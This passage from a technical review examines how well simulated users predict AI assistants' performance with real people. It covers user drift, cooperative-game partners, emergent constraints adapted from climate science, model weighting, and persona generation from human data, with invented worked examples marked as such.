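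The team averaged each assistant's ratings by difficulty level for math tutoring and by document type for documents, with three categories in each, which gave 27 points per task. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. With a profile of each user, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70. When the same rater read the human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents, so for tutoring the simulated conversations were not much worse than real ones. The simulated conversations also cost less than 3% as much.

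For tutoring, the best profile described only how a student interacts, such as how often they ask for clarification. Describing the student's writing style made messages look more human but had little effect on the ratings.

These correlations overstate how well the simulator ranks assistants. If people and simulated users both give lower ratings on hard problems, that alone produces a correlation across the 27 points, even if the simulator can't distinguish between tutors. For documents, people rated all the assistants except the Phi-3 models about equally, so there was little ranking to recover. GPT-4o also wrote each profile from the human conversation that the team later used for comparison. If a student turned curt because the tutor was poor, the profile might describe a curt student, and the simulated student would then be curt with the same tutor.

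Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the effect of this last fault in November 2026, using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as the simulator. When they turned a user's annoyance with one agent into a permanent trait, the simulated users ranked other agents less accurately. In another test, they told simulated users to approve broken work. They then applied VISTA, one of the older evaluation methods, which checks whether a simulated user stays consistent with its description. Even the VISTA measure that did best on this fault scored the faulty population above the sound one about 99% of the time. A developer who selected simulators by that measure would favor simulated users who can't tell good agents from bad ones.

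Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators. The one from *SimulatorArena* ranked agents most accurately, but the team's own simulator came closest to people's behavior. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its mistakes could make the agent rankings from the two groups look more alike than they are.

Results for search engines are more favorable. *AutoSim* (2026) compares a simulator's ranking of twelve conversational search systems with one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.66, so the rankings agreed on about 55 of the 66 pairs. But with so few systems, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 0.90, and the simulator ranked one system 10th that the institute had ranked third.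 The agreement came from the language model's ability to judge whether a document was relevant, while the persona made the simulator's behavior realistic.

Likeness still has some value as a guide, however. *SimEval-IR* (2026) reports that simulators whose clicking was less like people's also tended to rank search systems less accurately, with a correlation of −0.43 across two datasets and −0.75 in one of them. Both papers based the reference ranking on judgments of which documents were relevant, not on rankings by live users.

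### When a new assistant changes the customer

A comparison of two assistants is fair only if their customers are alike. In an experiment with people, random assignment makes the customers alike on average. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that simulated customers often differ between assistants even when they start from identical personas. A persona leaves most of a person unspecified, and the language model fills in the rest from context, including what the assistant says.

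Their example is a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model may infer that the man is a serious athlete. The other speaks in general terms, and the model may infer that he is fairly inactive. Lin and colleagues call this user drift. For a given persona, let $x$ stand for everything about the user that the persona leaves out. The average response to coach $a$ is

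$$\text{with people: } \sum_x E[Y \mid a, x]\,P(x) \qquad \text{in simulation: } \sum_x E[Y \mid a, x]\,P(x \mid a)$$

where $Y$ is the user's rating. The only difference is that in simulation the mix of users, $P(x \mid a)$, depends on the coach.

Suppose half of real 30-year-old men are serious athletes and half exercise casually. In simulation, the technical coach leads the model to play an athlete 80% of the time, and the general coach only 20%. The ratings are out of 10, and all the numbers are invented.

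| | Athletes' rating | Casual exercisers' rating | Average with people | Average in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical coach | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| General coach | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |

People prefer the general coach by 1 point, but the simulated users prefer the technical coach by 0.8, even though each simulated athlete and casual exerciser gives the same rating a real one would. This 1.8-point bias is the average effect of changing the mix of users while keeping the coach fixed. Going from 20% to 80% athletes raises the technical coach's average rating by 2.4 points, from 4.8 to 7.2, and the general coach's by 1.2 points, from 6.4 to 7.6.

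To detect drift, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users negative control questions, which are about things the treatment shouldn't change, such as race or citizenship. In one experiment, an assistant praised a book or film to one copy of each user and criticized it to another. In a second, a leading statement about immigration came before a survey question. The simulators were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 3 4B, GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen3-30B.

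Users who started with the same age and sex often gave substantially different answers to the control questions under the two treatments. Even without drift, chance typically makes the shares answering yes to an evenly split question differ by about 10 points with 30 answers per treatment, as in most of the experiments, and by about 25 points with the five used for Gemini. Some of the controls are also debatable, since a leading statement about immigration might change how real people describe their politics. In the film experiment, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B drifted very little. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring who would be having such a conversation.

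Their remedy is to describe each persona in more detail. They asked simulated users further questions under both treatments, chose one set of answers at random for each persona, and added it to both copies of that persona. In the invented example, the same athlete would then meet both coaches. Questions closely related to the subject, such as how often someone reads reviews before choosing a book, reduced drift in many cases. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift for several models. The measured effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues had no human results for comparison, so the settled effects may still have been wrong.

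### Cooperative games

Game-playing agents sometimes rank the same with simulated partners as with people. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, one agent did better than another with both a human proxy and people. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* reports a less informative case of agreement. The researchers trained three agents for Overcooked with the same learning method but different sets of partners. One set came from LIPO and another from CoMeDi. The third set practiced on games predicted by a world model, a program that learns to predict what happens next in the game. Forty people from the researchers' local university then each played 20 games with the three agents in a random sequence.

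The three agents scored about equally well with people, and the researchers describe this as consistent with their tests on held-out simulated partners. Those tests gave the following average numbers of dishes per game:

| Method that made the held-out partners | Agent trained with LIPO partners | Agent trained with CoMeDi partners | Agent trained with world-model partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 5.66 | 5.34 | 4.88 |
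| CoMeDi | 6.42 | 6.25 | 6.18 |
| World model | 4.88 | 3.75 | 6.62 |
| Average | 5.66 | 5.11 | 5.80 |

The agents' averages are fairly close, as their scores with people were. But when agents are nearly tied, there is hardly any ranking for a simulated population to reproduce. The order of the agents also depended on the population. The agent trained with world-model partners came last with LIPO's partners and first, by a wide margin, with partners from its own method. A researcher who had tested only with world-model partners would have predicted a clear winner among three agents that did about equally well with people.

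Agents with similar average results with people also differed in how much their results depended on the player. The agent trained with CoMeDi partners delivered 1.72 more dishes than its average when it played with people who often put soup on plates, and 1.87 fewer when it played with people who seldom did. For the agent trained with world-model partners, these differences were only 0.74 and 0.43. But that agent's results varied the most of the three agents' when they played with people who picked up unusually many or few onions.

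## Inferring human results from a pattern across simulators

An assistant's success rate varies across simulators, and most of those rates differ from its success rate with real people. But the errors may follow a pattern. If the assistant does worse with simulators that hold back more information, a developer could measure how much real people hold back and use the pattern to estimate the assistant's success rate with them.

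Climate scientists call this method an emergent constraint. They look for a relation across models between something they can measure now, X, and something unknown, Y. They then use a real measurement of X to estimate Y. The relation is called "emergent" because it can't be seen in a single model. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) describes similar methods in weather forecasting, cosmology and economics. The application to simulated users below is an analogy with invented numbers, not a published result.

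### Snow in spring and snow in a warmer climate

The standard example is Hall and Qu (2006), *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*. Snow reflects sunlight, so when warming melts it, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, which adds to the warming. The strength of this feedback over northern land varied threefold across 17 climate models, and observing it directly would take about a century.

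But snow also melts every spring. Hall and Qu defined X as the change in albedo (the share of sunlight the surface reflects) per degree of warming from April to May. Y was the same ratio for the long-term change between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries. They plotted each model as a point and fitted a straight line. Differences in X accounted for 92% of the variance in Y, and the slope was close to one, so a model's spring value predicted its long-term value well. They attribute this to snow responding so quickly to temperature that melting over one spring resembles melting over a century of warming.

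Hall and Qu then estimated the real X from almost 20 years of satellite and temperature records. Three models were very close to the observed range, while the feedback was too weak in eleven and too strong in three. They couldn't quantify every error in the satellite data, but the weakest models could be right only if those data overstated the spring drop in albedo by a factor of two.

The last step would be to read Y off the line at the observed X. Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues (2021) note in *Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate* that Hall and Qu didn't take this step.

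### From a line to an estimate

Cox, Huntingford and Williamson took that step in 2018 for climate sensitivity. Their X combines how much global temperature varies from year to year with how closely each year resembles the one before. The idea comes from statistical physics, which relates the size of a system's random fluctuations to how strongly it responds to an outside push.

In *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, Daniel Williamson and Sansom (2019) refitted the line and got a climate sensitivity of 1.23 + 12.06X. (Mark Williamson, a different researcher, co-wrote the 2018 constraint and the 2020 review.) The observed X is 0.13, which gives an estimate of 2.8°C. The 66% interval runs from 2.2 to 3.4°C, much narrower than the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change then considered likely.

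The uncertainty in such an estimate has four parts. Suppose there are $M$ models with values $x_m$ and average $\bar{x}$, and the fitted line has slope $b$. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the models around the line, $x_0$ the measured value of X, and $\sigma_x^2$ the variance of its measurement error. Then, approximately,

$$\text{variance of } Y = s^2 + s^2\left(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_m (x_m-\bar{x})^2}\right) + b^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2$$

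The first term is the scatter around the line. The second is uncertainty about where the line lies, which grows as the measured value moves away from the middle of the models' values. The third is the measurement error in X, scaled by the slope. The last is the error that all the models share, which researchers who use the standard method set to zero.

### What happened when new models arrived

In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) tested 11 existing constraints on climate sensitivity with climate models from the fifth phase of CMIP and the newer sixth phase. Eight of the relations were statistically significant in the fifth phase, but only five were in the sixth. The 66% intervals widened by 51% on average, and one relation changed direction.

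The 2018 constraint did especially badly. X accounted for 31% of the variance in climate sensitivity in the fifth phase but only 1% in the sixth. Its estimate rose from 3.0 ± 0.7°C to 3.7 ± 1.1°C. When the line is almost flat, the measurement of X hardly matters and the method returns roughly the average of the models, which was 3.74°C according to *Constraining Uncertainties in Multi-Model Projections of the Future Climate with Observations* (Schlund, 2021).

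The strength of a constraint based on low clouds over the ocean has varied widely between sets of models. With the fifth-phase models from the original study, X accounted for 38% of the variance. When Schlund and colleagues added 11 more models from the same phase, the figure fell to 5%. With sixth-phase models, it was 62%. A relation that depends so much on which models are available is hard to trust even when it fits well. Williamson and colleagues show that the snow relation, by contrast, has held in three generations of models.

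A constraint can also remain valid but stop being useful. Simpson and colleagues retested three constraints on winds and rainfall. One held and still narrowed the projections, and one didn't hold. The third held, but the newer models had become more accurate on X, so measuring X no longer ruled out much. The same could happen with simulated users. If every simulator learned to hold back information as people do, the remaining differences in their success rates would have other causes.

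Some of the relations that weakened may have been coincidences. Williamson and Sansom generated 43 imaginary models, each with 10,000 random outputs, and found that the strongest correlation between any two outputs was usually between 0.7 and 0.85. Developers usually have far fewer than 43 simulators. With eight, two unrelated measures have a 0.23% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.9 in either direction. But a developer who compares 30 behaviors with ten outcomes has 300 pairs, and if the pairs are independent, there is an even chance that at least one will pass 0.9 by luck.

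Schlund and colleagues also suggest that the newer models represent more processes, especially in clouds, so no single process explains as much of the spread. Simulators could change in the same way. This year's might differ from one another mainly in how much they hold back, and next year's in how soon they give up.

### How far to trust a constraint

The main defense of emergent constraints is that they are safe enough if researchers insist on a physical mechanism. Williamson and colleagues want a simple theory that predicts the relation and rests on testable assumptions. They have a stake in the method, since all three people behind the 2018 constraint co-wrote the review, as did Alex Hall. But they discuss the method's failures at length, and they would treat a relation found by searching through data only as a lead to investigate.

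Hall, Cox and colleagues point out in *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change* that a mechanism is easiest to verify when X and Y involve the same process at different speeds. Snow is such a case. Climate sensitivity results from many processes combined, and a plausible mechanism wasn't enough to make a constraint on it reliable. The 2018 constraint had one of the better theoretical arguments, although critics disputed the details, and the relation still almost vanished in the next generation of models.

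Williamson and Sansom have a different complaint. The standard calculation treats the real world as one more model, scattered around the same line as the others. Anyone who accepts that the models share even one bias, or all lack one relevant process, should therefore expect the interval to be too narrow. They propose letting the real world have its own line, which may differ from the models' line. How much it may differ depends on how confident the researcher is in the physical argument. For the 2018 constraint, this gives the following intervals for climate sensitivity:

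| Confidence in the physical argument | 66% interval (°C) | 95% interval (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (99%) | 2.2 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 4.4 |
| Very likely (90%) | 2.1 to 3.5 | 0.9 to 4.7 |
| Likely (66%) | 1.8 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 5.4 |
| Coin flip (50%) | 1.6 to 4.1 | −0.5 to 6.0 |

Lower confidence widens the interval but leaves its center near 2.8°C, so this remedy doesn't help if the line is in the wrong place. Williamson and Sansom suggest thinking of the real world's line as the one that models would show after endless improvement. By that standard, the sixth-phase models, whose estimate of 3.7°C lies outside the first two 66% intervals, give a rough indication of how much doubt to allow. Williamson and Sansom think that even the coin-flip setting is too generous for relations found only by searching through data, and that nobody should use the method for them.

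Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, want evidence of predictive skill as well as a plausible mechanism. They approach the problem from machine learning, where researchers trust a relation when it predicts data not used to find it. They also warn that modelers can adjust a model until its X matches observations without making its Y more accurate. User simulators have a similar problem. When Zhou and colleagues' persona prompt brought a simulator's politeness and pacing closer to people's, its success rates moved further from people's.

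These positions are compatible, and a developer could reasonably insist on all of them, though predictive skill is the hardest to fake.

### Eight invented simulators

Suppose a developer tests a new shopping assistant with eight simulators, two from each of four companies. X is the share of necessary details, such as the order number, that a customer gives only when asked. Y is the assistant's success rate. All the numbers are invented.

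| Simulator | Details held back (X) | Success rate (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8% | 90% |
| A2 | 22% | 72% |
| B1 | 12% | 81% |
| B2 | 28% | 71% |
| C1 | 16% | 80% |
| C2 | 32% | 63% |
| D1 | 18% | 80% |
| D2 | 24% | 71% |

The best-fitting straight line is Y = 96 − X, in percentage points, and X accounts for 93% of the variance in Y. The developer then examines logs of real customers using an older assistant and finds that they hold back 26% of details, with a standard error of 2 points. The estimated success rate with people is therefore 70%.

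Now suppose the logs had shown 50% instead. This is quite possible, since simulators tend to volunteer information that people don't. The table gives each part of the variance in both cases, leaving out shared error for now.

| | People hold back 26% | People hold back 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 70% | 46% |
| Scatter around the line | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Uncertainty in the line | 1.1 | 11.2 |
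| Measurement error in X | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total variance | 10.4 | 20.5 |
| Standard error | 3.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 95% interval | 62% to 78% | 35% to 57% |

The intervals extend 2.45 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, because eight simulators give only a rough estimate of the scatter. Uncertainty in the line is ten times as large in the second case, because 50% is well outside the simulators' range of 8% to 32%.

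### Why the wider interval is still too narrow

The formula widens the interval but still assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last simulator, and the eight simulators provide no evidence either way. If the assistant asks for all the missing details at once, holding back more of them might barely lower success beyond a certain point. If customers get tired of questions and leave, success might drop much faster.

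Adding a squared term, which lets the line bend, shows how much this matters. The curve fits the eight simulators about as well as the straight line does. At 26%, the estimate is still 70%, and the standard error rises only from 3.2 to 3.3 points. At 50%, the estimate is also similar, at about 50%, but the standard error rises from 4.5 to 14.3 points. The 95% interval then runs from about 14% to 87%, which is hardly more informative than a guess. Even this interval depends on the curve being simple. Williamson and colleagues therefore advise that the measured X fall well within the models' range.

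Staying within the range doesn't remove errors that all the simulators share. Suppose 15% of real customers leave before the end because the doorbell rings or they lose interest, and no simulator ever does. The true success rate for people who hold back 26% would then be about 60%, below the whole interval of 62% to 78%, and the plot would not show the problem. Hall and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in climate science, where the method can neither detect nor correct a bias that all the models share.

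The developer therefore has to estimate the size of the shared error using information from outside the plot. If its standard deviation is 5 points, the standard error at 26% rises from 3.2 to 6.0 points. In *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models*, Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019) multiply the spread of the models by a factor of at least 1, which the researcher chooses. Developers of AI systems can improve on this by comparing earlier estimates with what people actually did.

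### What would make the inference credible

The first step is to establish that holding back information causes the failures. In this example, the simulator's incompetence could cause them instead. A weak language model might leave out the order number and also give the wrong one when asked, so its customers would both hold back more and fail more, and success would still fall along the line. Real customers who hold back 26% of details because they are in a hurry, but who answer correctly when asked, might then succeed much more than 70% of the time.

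The developer can check this with an experiment on the simulators. Williamson and colleagues suggest changing one setting in a climate model. If the setting is part of the proposed mechanism, the model should move along the line, whereas changing an unrelated setting should not affect Y. Here, the developer could tell simulator A1 to hold back 28% of details instead of 8% and change nothing else. Its success rate should fall by about 20 points. Telling it to use a different greeting should make no difference.

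The developer should repeat the experiment with other companies' models, because a strong relation across many versions of one model may come from that model's design. Williamson and colleagues cite a cloud feedback that was highly correlated with climate sensitivity across versions of a single climate model, but not across different models. A line fitted to a thousand personas that run on one language model could mislead in the same way.

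A second check is to leave out all of one company's simulators, fit the line to the rest and predict the success rates of the ones left out. In the example, the predictions miss by 2.3 points on average and never by more than 4.2. Using the average of the remaining simulators would miss by 6.8 points, so the line has predictive value.

The developer should leave out whole companies because similar models can produce a correlation on their own. Suppose four simulators from one company all hold back about 10% and succeed about 85% of the time, while four from another hold back about 30% and succeed about 65% of the time. The correlation across the eight would be almost perfect, but there would effectively be only two data points, and any difference between the two companies' models could explain it. If the developer left out either company, the other four simulators would vary too little to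 fit a useful line, which would reveal the problem.

For the last check, the developer takes an older assistant whose success rate with people is known, runs the same eight simulators on it, fits a new line without using the human result, and sees whether the estimate matches that result. Repeating this for several past assistants would also show how large the simulators' shared error usually is.

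This check also tests whether X carries over from one assistant to another. The logs in the example came from customers using the older assistant. If the new one asks clearer questions or looks up order numbers on its own, people may hold back a different amount, and the developer would read the line at the wrong point.

A narrower Y would make this easier. An overall success rate resembles climate sensitivity because it depends on many things besides how much customers hold back, such as their patience and the difficulty of the task. The number of questions the assistant has to ask is closer to the snow case, since it follows almost directly from how much customers hold back.

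### When to measure the result directly

Often the developer should just test the assistant with people. With one conversation per person, a direct test has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ is the number of people. The table shows how many people a direct test would need to match the standard error of each estimate in the example.

| Estimate from the simulators | Standard error | People needed to match it |
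|---|---|---|
| People hold back 26%, no shared error | 3.2 points | about 200 |
| People hold back 26%, shared error of 5 points | 6.0 points | about 60 |
| People hold back 50%, the line may bend | 14.3 points | about 12 |

In the last case, an afternoon of testing with a dozen customers is as informative as the whole exercise with the simulators. It also requires no assumption about a line, and it includes the customers who wander off.

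Williamson and colleagues expect emergent constraints to be most useful where experiments on the real system are impossible or cumbersome. A shopping assistant that is ready to use can be tested directly without much difficulty. The inference is more useful when the outcome takes a long time to appear, such as whether customers still check the assistant's answers after a year, or when a failed conversation could seriously harm someone. It could also help a developer choose among 50 early designs that nobody has time to test with people, although the developer would still want to test the best two or three directly.

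## Reweighting and rebuilding a population with human data

Developers can use recordings of real people to correct a simulated population as well as to test it. They can reweight the population, which means keeping the existing members and changing how much each one counts, or build new members from the recordings. Reweighting takes less work, and climate scientists have a well-developed method for it.

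### Weighting by fit and independence

To project warming over this century, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, gave each of 33 climate models a weight:

$$w_i \propto \frac{\exp(-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2)}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2)}$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far model $i$ is from observations, and $S_{ij}$ measures how far it is from model $j$. The numerator is larger for models that fit the observations better, and the denominator is larger for models that are similar to others. For a model unlike any other, every term in the sum is nearly zero, so the denominator is about 1. For two identical models, $S_{ij}$ is 0 and the term is 1, so the denominator is 2. Each model then gets half the weight it would have had alone, so submitting the same model twice doesn't change the result.

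The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ determine what counts as close. A small $\sigma_D$ gives nearly all the weight to a few models, which can make the projection overconfident. Brunner and colleagues ran model-as-truth tests and chose the smallest $\sigma_D$ for which 80% of the pretend realities fell within the middle 80% of the weighted projections. They set $\sigma_S$ using repeated runs of the same model, which show how close true copies are. They also judged fit on five measures so that a model couldn't get a high weight by matching one measure by luck.

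In a test where 27 older models stood in for the real climate, weighting improved the skill of the projections by about 17% on average. For the real climate, weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century under high emissions from 4.1 to 3.7°C, because some of the models that project the most warming fit the past poorly.

By analogy, the same formula could weight user simulators. In an invented example, simulators A and B are near-copies ($S = 0.02$), and both are 0.4 from C. The constants are $\sigma_D = 0.3$ and $\sigma_S = 0.1$.

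| Simulator | Distance from people | Weight from fit alone | Weight from fit and independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 40% | 33% |
| B | 0.25 | 40% | 33% |
| C | 0.35 | 20% | 33% |

Weighting by fit alone gives 80% of the weight to what is essentially one simulator. The discount reduces that share to two thirds. The formula suits whole simulators, each of which plays many customers. If it were applied to individual simulated customers, it would give more weight to those closest to a typical person.

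A cruder approach is to count each family of models once. In *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS) for regional applications*, Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues compared long-term patterns of temperature and air pressure in 37 named models from CMIP's sixth phase and sorted them into 19 groups. They repeatedly picked one model at random from each group. On average, the median climate sensitivity fell by 0.43°C, to 3.44°C, because models with high sensitivity happened to be in larger groups. In the fifth phase, reducing 29 models to 20 groups lowered the median by only 0.11°C. So a developer can't tell from the number of near-copies how much they distort a result, and has to recompute the result without them.

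ClimSIPS picks small sets of climate models by scoring independence, fit and spread together, with weights the user chooses. A developer who can use only five simulators faces a similar choice and would probably give more weight to fit when estimating an average and more to spread when looking for failures.

Choosing simulators on fit alone is risky because the best performers may be closely related, so that their errors don't cancel when averaged. Abramowitz and colleagues report that Herger and others found this risk in climate models in 2018: models selected only for performance could have a less accurate average than models selected at random. As an invented example, suppose the five best simulators are each typically off by 9 points on an assistant's success rate, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, while five random ones are each off by 10 points, with a correlation of 0.3.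 The average of the best five will typically be off by 8.2 points, and the average of the random five by 6.6.

### Correcting the mix of behaviors

If the simulators produce the right behaviors in the wrong proportions, a developer can weight the behaviors instead. The importance weight of a behavior is its share among people divided by its share in the population. In this invented example, the developer has run 1,000 simulated conversations:

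| Customer's behavior | Simulated share | Human share | Weight | Assistant's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every detail correctly | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 90% |
| Leaves out a detail | 29% | 40% | 1.38 | 80% |
| Gives a wrong detail | 1% | 20% | 20 | 30% |

Weighting lowers the estimated success rate from 86.5% to 74%. The weighted estimate is correct if the simulated customers in each row behave like the real ones. But a fifth of it now depends on the ten conversations in the last row. If one of those had succeeded instead of failing, the estimate would have been 2 points higher.

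The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{700(0.57)^2 + 290(1.38)^2 + 10(20)^2} \approx 209$$

The ten conversations in the last row account for 4,000 of the 4,780 in the denominator. The standard error of the estimate is about 3 points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 conversations in the right proportions. The true standard error would be larger if the ten customers shared errors, because this formula covers only uneven weights.

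The weights are also uncertain. If the human shares came from 50 people, the 20% in the last row has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 31%. The estimated success rate could then range from 68% to 80%, even with unlimited simulated conversations.

When the simulator can produce a behavior on request, it's better to run 200 conversations with customers who give a wrong detail than to count ten such conversations 20 times each. If the population contains no such customers, no weighting can add them, and reweighting the other two rows would give an estimate of 85%.

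*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* uses importance weights to select personas, with the one million human questionnaire responses as the target. It then refines the match with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible.

### Generating partners from recorded play

Behavior cloning turns recordings into a human proxy, but a single proxy tends to blur different players together. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained a model that can produce many different partners. One part of it, the encoder, reads the record of a game and compresses the player's style into a list of 16 numbers, $z$. Another part, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from $z$ and what has happened so far. Training minimizes

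$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t}) + \beta\, D\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

averaged over the recorded games, where $\tau$ is the record of a game, $\tau_{<t}$ is the part before time $t$, and $q$ is the encoder's distribution over styles. The first term is the behavior-cloning objective with the style added. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the styles close to a standard bell curve, with $\beta$ setting its weight. Random draws from that curve should then decode into plausible players, including mixtures of recorded ones.

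A new agent practices with a newly drawn partner in every game. To make these partners more like humans, Liang and colleagues first trained the model that generates them on games between simulated partners. They then adjusted it with at most a few dozen human games and drew partner styles centered on the average human style.

They tested nine agents with 80 people recruited online, in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen where soups could contain onions or tomatoes and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. The table gives the agents' average scores with people. "Direct" agents trained with the original partners, or with a human proxy in the fourth row, and "generated" agents trained with partners from the generative model.

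| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Harder kitchen, direct | Harder kitchen, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum entropy and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

Strouse and colleagues found that training with Fictitious Co-Play beat training with an imitation of people. In this study the imitation did better in both kitchens, but the Fictitious Co-Play population had only 24 partners, compared with 96 in the original study. In the harder kitchen, the imitation also beat all three simulated populations when agents trained with them directly. In Counter Circuit, the easier kitchen, the maximum entropy population did much better than the imitation. Combining simulated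 and human games gave the highest scores in both kitchens, but its lead over imitation alone was not statistically significant in the harder one.

The generative model couldn't supply a strategy missing from its data. CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes in the harder kitchen, so neither did the partners generated from them. With few human games to learn from, the model could also overfit. In an earlier round of tests with people, the agent scored 34 in the harder kitchen when Liang and colleagues adjusted the whole model to the human games, and 104 when they adjusted only the decoder. They attributed the lower score to overfitting. Stronger regularization, which limits how far a model can adapt to its data, largely fixed the problem.

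*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) takes a similar approach to conversation. It compresses a user's side of a conversation into a learned code, draws new codes, and turns each into instructions for a simulator.

### More realistic simulated users

Three other methods from 2026 use human conversations, one as the target for a search, one as a source of individual profiles, and one as a source of statistics.

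*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) searches for a program that writes realistic personas. As in Paglieri and colleagues' search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the program, but here the scores depend on human data. Each conversation becomes a point with 19 features, such as words per message and how often the customer pushes back. A classifier estimates how human each simulated conversation looks. A second score measures how well the simulated points $F$ and the human points $H$ cover each other, starting from

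$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\min_{f \in F}\|h-f\| + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\min_{h \in H}\|f-h\|$$

The first half is large if some people have no persona near them, and the second is large if some personas resemble nobody.

The search began with general traits such as terseness and skepticism and ended with specific instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the opening message or answering only one question at a time. In retail tasks, the simulated customers overlapped 79% with people, compared with 56% for the default simulator. To calculate the overlap for a feature, the smaller of the simulated and human shares at each value is added up. The percentages average these overlaps across features, so they don't measure how the features combine. Still, 16 readers judged the new simulated customers human 80.4% of the time, about as often as real people (80.0%)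 and far more often than the default simulator (46.5%).

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, propose judging a simulator by how well assistants trained with it perform with real people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* includes such a test, comparing an assistant trained on conversations with the default simulator to one trained on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the assistant trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other 29.5%. If the chats were split evenly, that difference is only a little over one standard error, although comparing the assistants task by task gave a larger effect. A language model suggested what participants might say next, so their behavior wasn't entirely their own.

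*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extracted 7,275 profiles from WildChat, the same collection that Mehri and colleagues used, instead of searching for personas. For each user, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 commands, such as to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with examples quoted from that user's messages. The examples show the simulator how far to take each habit, since commands alone can produce a caricature.

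A language model tested the profiles by comparing 600 real conversations with simulated versions on five aspects of behavior. The share of matches rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way, so the gain came from the other four aspects, whose average rose from 6.9% to 33.3%. The team removed quotations that came from the conversation under test but kept the commands. In 530 of the 600 cases, the simulator therefore had a description based at least partly on the conversation it was supposed to reproduce. The match would probably be worse for new conversations.

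When Zhu and colleagues gave these profiles to simulated customers in τ-bench, the assistant's success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, averaged over six simulators. The effect ranged from a 15.5-point drop to a 7.3-point rise. Some failures were plausible. One terse customer asked the assistant to cancel the reservations "as listed", and it canceled four instead of two. Other failures were simulator errors, as when a hesitant customer agreed to a cancellation it had been instructed to refuse. Without human results for comparison, the average drop isn't evidence that the new success rates are more accurate.

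The third method combines attributes of real users instead of copying individuals. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) had a language model compare 600 real coding conversations in small groups and list the ways users differed. After merging duplicates, they had either 84 or 465 attributes, depending on the instructions. They recorded which attributes each conversation had and used these records to draw combinations for simulated users. The sampler can pick attributes one at a time, with each choice depending on earlier ones. When too few real conversations match the combination so far, it ignores the least informative earlier choices. This lets it create combinations that nobody in the data showed, without choosing every attribute independently.

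The team tested the simulated users on 5,000 other coding conversations using Mehri and colleagues' measures. In the table, coverage is the share of clusters of real behavior that contain at least one simulated user. The generic personas came from PersonaHub, a large synthetic collection. The last columns use the 84-attribute list.

| Simulator | Coverage, no persona | Coverage, generic personas | Coverage, sampled attributes | Jensen–Shannon divergence, no persona | Jensen–Shannon divergence, sampled attributes |
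|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 59% | 78% | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 26% | 73% | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39% | 42% | 78% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
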